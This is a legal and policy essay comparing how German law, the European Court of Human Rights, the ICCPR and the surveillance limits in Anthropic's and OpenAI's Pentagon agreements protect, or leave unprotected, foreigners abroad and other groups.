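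More now depends on the Independent Control Council, which takes over oversight of the intelligence services. Reporter ohne Grenzen considers it too poorly equipped for the larger job. The data protection commissioner, who might have provided a second check, cannot sue when the BND refuses access to its files, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*. Oversight matters especially to foreigners. Under the 2016 law, the BND never had to notify foreigners abroad that it had surveilled them, even unlawfully, and people who never learn of an interception will not complain about it.

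The debate at the bill's first reading, like the American debate over Section 702, was mostly about what the state might do at home, even though the constitution now covers foreigners abroad. Hausding (2026), in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, reports that two opposition parties, the far-right AfD and the Left Party, attacked new powers for the domestic intelligence agency, such as secretly entering homes. The Greens, also in opposition, wanted a more capable BND and less ambitious plans for domestic work.

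### Wieder and Guarnieri: where an interception happens

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg extended protection to foreigners abroad by different reasoning. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, in which 46 countries promise to secure rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction". A country's jurisdiction is mainly its own territory, with exceptions such as when it controls foreign territory or holds a prisoner abroad. None of these exceptions obviously covers a person abroad whose email an agency has copied.

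The court at first avoided the problem. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), its Grand Chamber examined the mass interception that Edward Snowden had revealed. Lexploria's copy of the ruling lists American, Egyptian and Hungarian civil liberties groups among the applicants. Britain had not disputed jurisdiction over them, and the judges assumed it. Like their German colleagues, they accepted bulk interception in principle but objected to how Britain carried it out. No independent body authorized the warrants, the applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and search terms linked to a particular person needed no prior approval.

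The question then arose in a case brought by Joshua Wieder, an American in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian in Berlin. Both researched information security and privacy. They had asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against British intelligence agencies, to investigate whether the agencies had intercepted their messages. The tribunal refused. According to Lexxion's *ECtHR Rules on UK Intelligence Services’ Surveillance*, it held that Britain owed the two men no duty of privacy merely because their communications passed through the country while they were abroad.

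In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that an interference with the privacy of communications takes place where an agency intercepts, searches, examines and uses them, and that the injury to the sender or recipient takes place there too. It rejected Britain's argument that privacy cannot be separated from the person and that any harm to Wieder's private life therefore occurred in Florida. The judges compared the interception with a house search, in which British police are bound by the Convention even if the owner is abroad. Because the interception took place in Britain, the court found that Britain had jurisdiction and had violated both men's rights, for the reasons given in *Big Brother Watch*. The violation concerned an older legal regime that Britain had already replaced.

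The ruling can protect people of any nationality on any continent, but whether it does depends on where their communications are and where the agency works on them. If the journalist in Nairobi writes to the source in Ohio and a British agency copies the message from a cable in Cornwall, the Convention protects the journalist. If British officers instead tap, store and read the message in Kenya, the reasoning in *Wieder* would not protect the journalist. If an agency copies the message in Kenya but analyses it in England, the journalist would have a good argument, because searching and examining are on the court's list. The judges did not have to decide such a case.

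Protection can therefore depend on the route a message takes. As the Federal Constitutional Court observed, networks choose routes by technical criteria "that have no regard to national borders", and neither the journalist nor the source would know the route. The German rule avoids this problem because it applies to the BND wherever the agency works. The house comparison has the same limit. In *Verdugo-Urquidez* the suspect was in California but his houses were in Mexico, so a test based on where the search took place would also have put that search outside the United States.

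Applied to Section 702, however, the Strasbourg court's reasoning would place all 350,000 or so targets within American territorial jurisdiction, because American companies hand over the messages in the United States. The United States is not a party to the European Convention, and the treaty that does bind it is worded differently.

### "Within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction"

That treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also binds Germany, Britain and Kenya. Article 17 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with anyone's privacy or correspondence. But under Article 2, each state agrees to "respect and to ensure" the Covenant's rights to all individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction".

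The United States reads "and" literally: a person must be both on American territory and under American jurisdiction. The drafting history also supports this reading. Eleanor Roosevelt, who represented the United States, proposed the words "within its territory" in 1950 so that the Covenant would not oblige the country to legislate for people in the lands it then occupied. American officials set out this reading to the Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, in 1995 and repeated it in 2014. The house comparison from *Wieder* does not counter it, because the text refers to the location of the individual, not of the message. On this view, the safeguards for foreigners in Executive Order 14086 are a policy, not a treaty duty. The reading also excludes the American in Berlin, because Article 2 does not contain the citizenship test that protects that person under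 American statutes.

The Human Rights Committee holds that a state owes the Covenant's rights to people who are either in its territory or under its jurisdiction. Its General Comment No. 31 (2004) extends those rights to anyone "within the power or effective control" of the state, even outside its territory. The Committee had held this view since 1981, when it considered the case of a man whom Uruguayan agents had kidnapped in Argentina. It called it "unconscionable" to let a state commit violations abroad that it could not commit at home. The rest of the Covenant gives this reading some support. Article 12, for example, gives people the right to enter their own country, which only someone outside it needs. In 2014 the Committee told the United States that its surveillance must be lawful, necessary and proportionate "regardless of the nationality or location" of the people it watches. However,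 "effective control" describes kidnapping someone much better than copying their email, and the Committee has no power to bind states.

Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, tried to solve this in *Human Rights Treaties and Foreign Surveillance* (2015) by separating the two verbs in Article 2. To "respect" a right, a state must only refrain from violating it, which it can do anywhere because it controls its own agents. To "ensure" a right, it must also protect people from others, which takes police, courts and control of the territory. Milanovic therefore argued that the duty to respect should have no territorial limit. Harold Koh, the State Department's senior lawyer, had drawn a similar distinction in an internal 2010 memo, but he still required some control over the person, and the government did not adopt his conclusion.

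Milanovic's position would in effect cover everyone, and it suits surveillance better than a test designed for prisons and occupied territory. But it fits the wording of Article 2 poorly, because the territorial phrase follows both verbs. It also worries governments, because the same logic would bring every air strike abroad under human rights treaties. Milanovic answered that a covered operation is still lawful if the state can show a legal basis, a legitimate aim and a proportionate method, and that foreign intelligence will often meet this test.

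Asaf Lubin, a scholar of intelligence law, thought that giving foreigners abroad the same protection as people at home was too far from what states do. In *"We Only Spy on Foreigners"* (2018), Lubin argued that governments everywhere keep one set of rules for surveillance at home and a looser set for surveillance abroad, and that a universal right to identical protection is a myth. Germany is an awkward example for supporters of identical protection, because it and Brazil sponsored a United Nations resolution on privacy in the digital age in 2013, but three years later its parliament passed a law on the assumption that foreigners abroad had no constitutional right to privacy. Lubin feared that governments would ignore a standard none of them meets, and preferred separate minimum rules written for foreign surveillance.

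Defenders of the universal reading reply that widespread conduct does not change a treaty unless the parties agree that the conduct reflects what the treaty means, and states have plainly not agreed. They can also accept much of Lubin's description. The German judges also cited American, British and French surveillance laws, but they did so to explain why the BND needed broad powers, not to deny that foreigners had rights. Lubin's evidence is a strong argument against equal protection in every detail, but a much weaker one against requiring a state to justify each difference. The German law of 2021, which has looser rules for foreigners and a court-like body to apply them, is fairly close to what Lubin proposed.

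## Anthropic: a public policy for everyone and a contract about domestic surveillance

German and American law both protect foreigners abroad less than their own people. A company can promise more, at least on paper, and Anthropic does. Its published *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent".

### A rule about "a person"

The ban covers monitoring someone's location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations. It applies to live monitoring and to "analysis of previously collected data". The examples include facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management. Customers may not unmask anonymous people to surveil them, or build tools for the forbidden kinds of surveillance. Nationality and location make no difference, so the rule is universal and protects all five people, including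 the journalist in Nairobi.

The ban protects everyone because it uses the words "a person". It appears under the heading "Universal Usage Standards", but Anthropic defines these standards as prohibitions that "apply to all users and use cases", so "universal" refers to the customers who must follow the ban, not the people they might watch.

The surveillance section does not use the word "mass" either, so tracking even one person without consent breaks the rule. This makes it stricter than any of the laws discussed so far. For example, a detective with a warrant could not use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to follow a suspect. Anthropic does allow analysis people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account, and aggregated or anonymized analysis, provided the customer does not use it for a forbidden purpose. A separate privacy section protects people less equally in effect, because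 it forbids violations of privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws", which differ from country to country.

The present version of the policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents. The policy's central idea dates to at least 2025, when a version quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* barred tracking "a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent". Anthropic rewrote its language on law enforcement that year, but its *Usage policy update* (2025) said the new wording did not change what customers could do.

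### Contracts tailored to a government

The same policy lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities", if Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The policy does not specify which governments qualify or commit Anthropic to publishing the terms. An American intelligence agency's legal authorities already distinguish U.S. persons from everyone else, so a contract adapted to them can bring that distinction into the company's rules without mentioning nationality.

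Anthropic announced its first such exceptions in June 2024. *Expanding access to Claude for government* explains that they let selected agencies use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activities. All other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. That list does not mention domestic surveillance, but it is only illustrative. Because the exceptions covered only foreign intelligence, the ordinary ban on tracking people still applied to domestic surveillance with no foreign intelligence purpose.

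That exception depends on the purpose of the analysis, not directly on who the person is. It clearly removes the journalist's protection. If an agency lawfully intercepts the journalist's call to the source in Ohio and asks Claude to analyse it, that is also foreign intelligence analysis, so the exception seems to cover the American's half of the conversation too. The German student in Boston could also lose protection if a judge approved surveillance of the student under FISA.

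At first, Anthropic allowed the exceptions only for its less capable models. It later built the Claude Gov models for national security customers, and in 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its later lawsuit, describes a government addendum to the usage policy that "broadly prohibited" using Claude for purposes including lethal autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance.

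Anthropic can do little to enforce this limit. It monitors ordinary customers and can suspend them, but it told the court that it cannot enforce the policy in the Pentagon's operational deployments and cannot directly see how the military uses the model. In practice, the limit depends on the Pentagon keeping its promise. If the contract's wording is vague, the Pentagon's own lawyers will probably decide what it means.

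### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic's policy caused conflict with law enforcement before it did with the military. In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that the restrictions frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Gizmodo, one administration official complained that the company was passing moral judgment on how these agencies work. The undocumented worker in Texas had more at stake in this dispute than in the later one with the Pentagon, because the public rule protects "a person" regardless of immigration status.

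That same month, Anthropic began negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. For the first time, the Pentagon insisted on the right to "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic offered to relax its restrictions as long as the military did not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It therefore did not insist on protecting foreigners abroad. Anthropic had already allowed foreign intelligence analysis in 2024, and it was now willing to negotiate almost everything in its policy beyond those two conditions.

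In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeals ruling closely. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to take what it needed. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, and the next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The two sides kept talking, and on March 4 the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received formal notice of the supply-chain risk designation later that day.

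Nobody publicly defended mass surveillance of Americans. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department had no interest in it and that it was illegal. Amodei said that some of it is legal, such as the analysis of purchased records. Anthropic's condition would not have barred any lawful use if Parnell was right about the law, but if Amodei was right, a contract for all lawful uses would have permitted some of the surveillance that Parnell said the department didn't want.

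The Pentagon's deeper objection was to letting a supplier set such conditions at all. In an internal memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, argued that those accountable to the American people should define the terms of war, "not profit-seeking corporations." Amodei had told the Pentagon that he knew of no operation the restrictions had obstructed.

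### Whom "mass domestic surveillance" covers

In his statement of February 26, Amodei rejects "mass domestic surveillance" without defining any of the three words. The two senses of "domestic" can each be used alone or combined in two ways, which gives four possible readings.

| | Anyone in the United States | Americans anywhere | Only Americans in the United States | Anyone with either tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
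| American in Ohio | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| American living in Berlin | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| German student in Boston | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Undocumented worker in Texas | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Kenyan journalist in Nairobi | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The ordinary meaning of "domestic" suggests that the limit depends on where people are, as does the contrast Amodei draws with "lawful foreign intelligence". But the contrast is not exact, since agencies also gather foreign intelligence inside the United States. Amodei's example of purchased records suggests that the limit depends on nationality, because he mentions only Americans' records. But the example may not mark the limit of the rule, and the same passage later refers to "any person's life". The broadest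 version in the table would match the ban on targeting in Section 702, and nothing in the statement rules it out.

The journalist would benefit only if "domestic" meant the home country of whichever government was using Claude. Then a Kenyan ministry that accepted the same term could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Kenyans. But Amodei was writing about a contract with the Pentagon, and even on this reading the Pentagon could watch the journalist.

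Amodei's reasons for the limit apply more widely than the limit itself. He calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". This is a good reason for a special rule at home, because a government that can watch all its voters can intimidate the people who are supposed to control it. Any democracy could adopt such a rule. The reason applies less well to the student and the worker, who live under the government's power but can't vote.

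The next sentence of the statement omits the word "domestic" and warns that AI-driven mass surveillance threatens "our fundamental liberties". "Our" may mean Americans or people generally. Amodei then argues that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. If the problem is weak legal protection, the journalist has a stronger claim to protection than someone in Ohio. A defender of the narrower limit could answer that American law has not fallen behind in the journalist's case, because Congress deliberately allowed agencies to target foreigners abroad.

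The wording does not show what Amodei wanted. He may think foreign surveillance is legitimate. The statement offers some support for this, as it opens with the importance of using AI to defend democracies against "autocratic adversaries". He may also have asked for the most the Pentagon was likely to grant, because a ban on watching foreigners would have excluded Claude from much of the intelligence work the Pentagon was buying it for.

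In court, Anthropic described the limit in terms of nationality more often. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asserts that its usage policy "has always conveyed" that Claude should not be used for "surveillance of Americans en masse". The public policy does forbid that, but only because it protects everyone. The complaint also mentions Claude's ability to analyse data about "American citizens", while the later brief uses "domestic mass surveillance" and "mass surveillance of Americans" interchangeably.

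Others changed the wording further. The appeals judges wrote "mass domestic surveillance" in an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, but "mass surveillance of Americans" in their September opinion. Parloff (2026), covering a hearing for *Lawfare*, wrote of surveillance "of the U.S. population", which would include the student and the worker. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* used "American citizens", which would leave out even a green-card holder in Ohio. These writers were summarizing and had no reason to choose their words with the five in mind, but contracts based on these phrases would each protect a different group.

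### The missing definition of "mass surveillance"

Wittes supported Anthropic's lawsuit but thought the company's limit on surveillance needed improvement. He looked for an existing legal category that could replace the undefined term "mass surveillance". A ban on only unlawful surveillance would achieve nothing, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses.

Another option was to let Claude help intercept communications only under programmes that Congress has authorized. Claude could then work on Section 702 collection but not on interception under Executive Order 12333. Wittes found this clever but inadequate, because it would not cover satellite images, bank records or a giant DNA database. Although written for Americans, the limit would incidentally have given the journalist in Nairobi some protection. An agency could have used Claude to intercept the journalist's messages through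 an American email company, but not to tap a cable in Kenya under the executive order.

Wittes's own proposal applies to covert, bulk collection of data on a large number of "American nationals" for intelligence purposes, without a warrant or other legal process. This wording is clearer than Amodei's phrase and would cover the American in Berlin, but it would exclude the student and the worker. Wittes acknowledged that it would not stop ICE from using Claude to find migrants, and thought the remedy was for Anthropic to do no business with ICE.

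He would also have limited the ban to acquiring data because, he warned, a ban on analysis might cover studies of COVID vaccination or a map of where Americans live in an area the military is thinking of bombing. His limit would have left the government free to analyse whatever data it already holds, but analysis worried Amodei most.

Anthropic's brief, filed six weeks later, comes closest to a reply. In it, the company argues that Claude is unsafe for domestic mass surveillance because current law does not account for "what AI can do with enormous quantities of information about Americans". Anthropic thus objects to the analysis of information, so it evidently did not accept Wittes's narrower version. It does not explain how much information, or about how many people, makes surveillance "mass".

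The public usage policy distinguishes tracking a person from analyzing aggregated or anonymized data, which suggests a partial answer. It would allow counting vaccinations by county but not using vaccination records to follow one patient's movements. An intelligence agency could hardly accept the policy's consent requirement, since it would have to ask its targets. But a contract could keep the distinction without requiring consent, and apply it to Americans, to everyone in the country, or to people everywhere.

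### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March while the case continued. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) quotes Lin's finding that punishing Anthropic for bringing public scrutiny to the dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Lin set that designation aside on August 27.

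The challenge to the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

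The majority read the 2018 law broadly. A supply-chain risk includes the possibility that "any person" might manipulate a product to stop it from working, and the judges held that a good motive is no defence. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch and cannot alter a model after delivery. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on versions that are never updated. They also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

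The two courts differed over why the Pentagon had acted, but their rulings on the designations are compatible. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other law, which defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly. Anthropic therefore won against one designation but remains excluded under the other.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" to mean deceptive and subversive acts, because it appears in the statute alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Her warning applies to any limit on surveillance, no matter whom it protects. A company that insisted on protecting the journalist in Nairobi would run at least as great a risk as Anthropic did,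 while asking the Pentagon to give up far more.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

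No judge in the litigation has had to decide who counts as "domestic". A footnote in Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), which supported neither side, raised "significant concerns" about surveillance of both U.S. and non-U.S. persons. But the footnote is about the use of AI inside the United States, so it covers the student and the worker more than the journalist. The groups set the subject aside and devoted the brief to the laws of war.

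### Claude's constitution and the models built for the military

Anthropic also tries to influence what Claude will agree to do. In January 2026 it published a 79-page "constitution" that describes the values it wants Claude to have, and it uses the document in training. A model that learned to refuse certain kinds of surveillance might protect people even where a contract did not.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to a government customer, which says Claude should refuse to help with "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The passage applies regardless of nationality, so it covers protesters in Nairobi as well as protesters in Ohio. But its test is whether the use of power is legitimate, and a government would argue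 that surveillance approved by Congress and a court passes that test. The passage is therefore much less definite than the usage policy about what it forbids.

Anthropic's constitution may not apply to military models at all. In it, Anthropic states that it is "written for our mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some specialized models do not fully fit it. The company told *TIME* that models deployed to the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern these models, which is slightly stronger than the quotation supports, since "wouldn't necessarily" leaves open that some of it still applies. Anthropic confirmed in its brief that Claude Gov has different guardrails. It gave the benign example that ordinary Claude may refuse to handle classified documents, while Claude Gov is better at working with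 them.

Abiri makes a stronger point in observing that the constitution played no part in the confrontation with the Pentagon, where the limits at issue were contractual. The war with Iran also showed how much those limits differed from the public policy. According to several accounts Abiri cites, the American command running the strikes in March 2026 used Claude as its main AI tool, both for intelligence assessments and to identify targets. The current usage policy lists battlefield management among the forbidden ways of tracking "a person", but people in Iran had no such protection from the Pentagon's use of the model.

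Abiri mainly objects that a team in San Francisco chose the values of a system that people use in dozens of countries. He criticizes Anthropic for leaving out of the new constitution the results of a 2023 experiment, in which the company helped about a thousand people draft principles for a model. All of the participants were Americans, so adopting their principles would have given the American public a say in what Claude refuses to do but would still have left out the journalist.

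### Work with the NSA

After its break with the Pentagon, Anthropic continued to work with the NSA, which is part of the same department. In early June 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the agency to help it use Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.

Accounts of that report differ on what the NSA was doing with the model. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, presents it as already in use for offensive cyber operations. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, considers it unclear whether the engineers or Mythos were actively involved in hacking. He adds that Axios reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos despite the federal ban. The Pentagon had allowed up to 180 days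 to remove Anthropic's products, so the NSA may not have been breaking the Pentagon's order.

The government itself soon restricted this work. Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to a June 24 report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

Helping the NSA was consistent with Amodei's February statement, which listed "cyber operations" among the government's existing uses of Claude. It is harder to reconcile with the 2024 exceptions, which kept the ban on "malicious cyber operations", unless Anthropic does not count lawful government hacking as malicious or has since agreed to different terms. If the NSA used Mythos to break into a phone network in Nairobi, it could expose the calls of every Kenyan customer without violating the limit Amodei set in February.

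## OpenAI and Google: the Pentagon contracts and the words "U.S. persons"

On February 27, 2026, the day after Anthropic's public refusal, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". Hours earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said its contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance. It published part of the wording on February 28 and, after a backlash from employees and users, announced additions on March 2. The additions specify that they protect "U.S. persons and nationals", while Amodei's phrase did not specify whom it protected.

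### What changed between February 28 and March 2

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces both sets of wording. Under the February text, any handling of "private information" for intelligence must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose. The Pentagon also may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". These terms forbid very little, because the Pentagon already had to obey those laws and monitoring under any rule at all is arguably constrained.

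The words "private information" left a bigger gap. An agency that buys location histories or browsing records can argue that information sold openly is not private. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* concluded that the February text would have left such data "up for grabs". A dispute over purchased data may also have ended the talks with Anthropic. Scott cites a *New York Times* story that said the government wanted to collect and analyse "unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans".

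Altman asked the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, to rework the contract, and two sentences were added. Under the first, OpenAI's models "shall not be intentionally used" for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other laws. Under the second, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

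This is a clear improvement for Americans. The ban now covers purchased data, and it also seems to cover tracking a single person, because neither sentence contains the word "mass". Anthropic had asked only for a limit on mass surveillance.

Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, points out that the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", could either reinforce the ban or put a condition on it. If they are a condition, the ban doesn't cover surveillance that the law allows. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, leans towards that reading because the rest of the published text also defines its limits by laws that the Pentagon interprets. OpenAI replies that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and that the contract makes this explicit, but this is reassuring only if both sides mean the same thing by "surveillance".

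OpenAI also says the contract refers to the laws "as they exist today", so that later changes in the law cannot loosen it. If so, the American in Berlin may benefit. A FISA rule that lapsed in June required a judge's order before an agency targeted a U.S. person abroad, and the Pentagon would still have to follow that rule when using OpenAI's models. Tillipman cautions that outsiders cannot tell how this clause works without the full contract, which neither side has published.

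### A place, a status, or both

If "domestic" refers to place, the phrase "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" covers only people who are in the United States and also have the right legal status. The sentence about tracking omits "domestic", so it covers people with that status wherever they are. Section 702, by contrast, bars agencies from targeting anyone who is either in the United States or a U.S. person.

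| | "Domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", if "domestic" means place | "Tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals" | Section 702's ban on targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| American living in Berlin | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| German student in Boston | Not covered | Not covered | Covered while in the country |
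| Undocumented worker in Texas | Not covered | Not covered | Covered while in the country |
| Kenyan journalist in Nairobi | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The table uses FISA's definition of a U.S. person. The published text doesn't define the term, but FISA's definition is the most likely one because the clause cites FISA. The Treasury's definition, which includes any person in the United States, would also cover the student and the worker.

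The American in Berlin is the hardest case. The sentence about tracking begins "For the avoidance of doubt", a phrase lawyers use to explain a rule rather than add to it. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the sentence only explains a ban on surveillance inside the United States. The American's lawyer would answer that "domestic" can also mean "of one's own people", which would make the two sentences consistent.

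The additions give the student and the worker less protection than the statute does. An agency may not target the student's email account under Section 702, but it could buy the student's location history and have OpenAI's model reconstruct a month of movements without breaching the additions. The worker could be exposed too. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) imagines the military using OpenAI's tools to follow people across the stretches of the border that the government has designated "National Defense Areas".

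The contract still gives the two of them some protection. The February text requires compliance with FISA, including Section 702's ban on targeting people in the country. It also rules out domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in civilian policing, and other law. Neither provision depends on nationality, but both repeat duties the Pentagon already had. The protection the company added, against the use of purchased data, covers only U.S. persons and nationals. Neither version protects the journalist, and an agency would cite a "defined foreign intelligence purpose" to justify watching the journalist.

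### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

Both new sentences cover only purposeful surveillance. Section 702 uses "intentionally" similarly, which allows incidental collection. Suppose a military analyst asks OpenAI's model to trace every phone near the journalist at a conference in Nairobi. If the American from Ohio was there, the answer will include that person's movements, and the Pentagon can say it never intended to monitor an American.

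U.S. Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if even one percent of those users were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking. The one percent is hypothetical, since nobody has published the real share.

History also supports critics of the wording. In 2013 Senator Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and then "Not wittingly". Documents Edward Snowden disclosed a few months later showed that the agency routinely did, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

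A qualifier such as "intentionally" has some justification, because Americans turn up in almost any large collection of foreign data, and a ban on ever processing their information would stop most intelligence analysis. But a contract can allow for accidents and still regulate what happens next. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results or adding procedures that apply when such results appear. The published text does neither, and Tillipman warns that "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition".

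It is also unclear whether searching stored data counts as surveillance. The government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting information, so looking up an American in a database it already holds is not surveillance. The laws the contract cites do not generally define "tracking" or "monitoring". For purchased data, the word "use" supports a good argument against the government's reading, but the published sentences have no matching word for intercepted communications. The American in Ohio may therefore have a clearer claim over a purchased location history than over a recorded phone call.

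### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

American courts traditionally held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect records a person has left with a third party, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records, finding seven days of them so revealing that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand them over. The Court extended this protection to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026.

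According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, agencies read both rulings as limits on compelled disclosure. Because data brokers sell willingly, the agencies believe they don't need a warrant to buy from them. Both cases did concern compelled disclosure, but the argument fits the Court's reasoning much less well, because a location history reveals just as much when an agency buys it. No court has ruled on the purchases, and Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its legal rationale, despite years of questions from Congress.

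Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. Bang and Gallagher reported for Bloomberg News that officials value such data because it can yield intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals. Yet when asked online whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercial data at scale, OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". Wyden, who has exposed several of these programmes, told The Intercept that anyone who denies they exist "simply doesn't know what they're talking about". Mulligan's mistake is serious because OpenAI's confidence in the contract rests partly on its view of what the law already forbids.

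Older software joined datasets by matching names or phone numbers. A language model can also read raw posts and transcripts and infer who wrote them or what the writer believes. An analyst can start from a trait instead of a name, and ask, for example, who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* argues that this undermines the safeguards for Americans in intercepted communications, because the rules for searching Section 702 data apply when an analyst enters an identifier such as an American's name or email address. A model can find the same person from the meaning of the text, without an identifier being entered or anything appearing in the log. It would then be difficult to prove that the monitoring was "deliberate".

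The executive branch's own rules also focus on Americans. Under a 2024 framework, intelligence agencies decide whether a purchased dataset is sensitive partly by whether it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifiable information, a criterion that a file on a million Kenyans could fail to meet. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security calls for respect for the Constitution and for laws protecting "the privacy of American citizens", which, read literally, excludes green-card holders.

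### The NSA, and who checks the Pentagon

OpenAI announced on March 2 that the Pentagon had also "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This protects the journalist in Nairobi more than any definition of a U.S. person could, because it restricts the customer and so protects anyone that customer would have watched, whatever their nationality.

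The exclusion may have gaps. Laperruque asks whether NSA staff could use the models while serving on a joint task force, or have another part of the military run a task for them. The exclusion also does not appear in the contract sentences that OpenAI published. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract. (Carson co-founded a political committee that Anthropic partly funds.) Poulson found that OpenAI also had a $3.5 million contract with U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, at the time of the announcement. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict the announcement, but the command is close to the NSA. Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, once led both at the same time.

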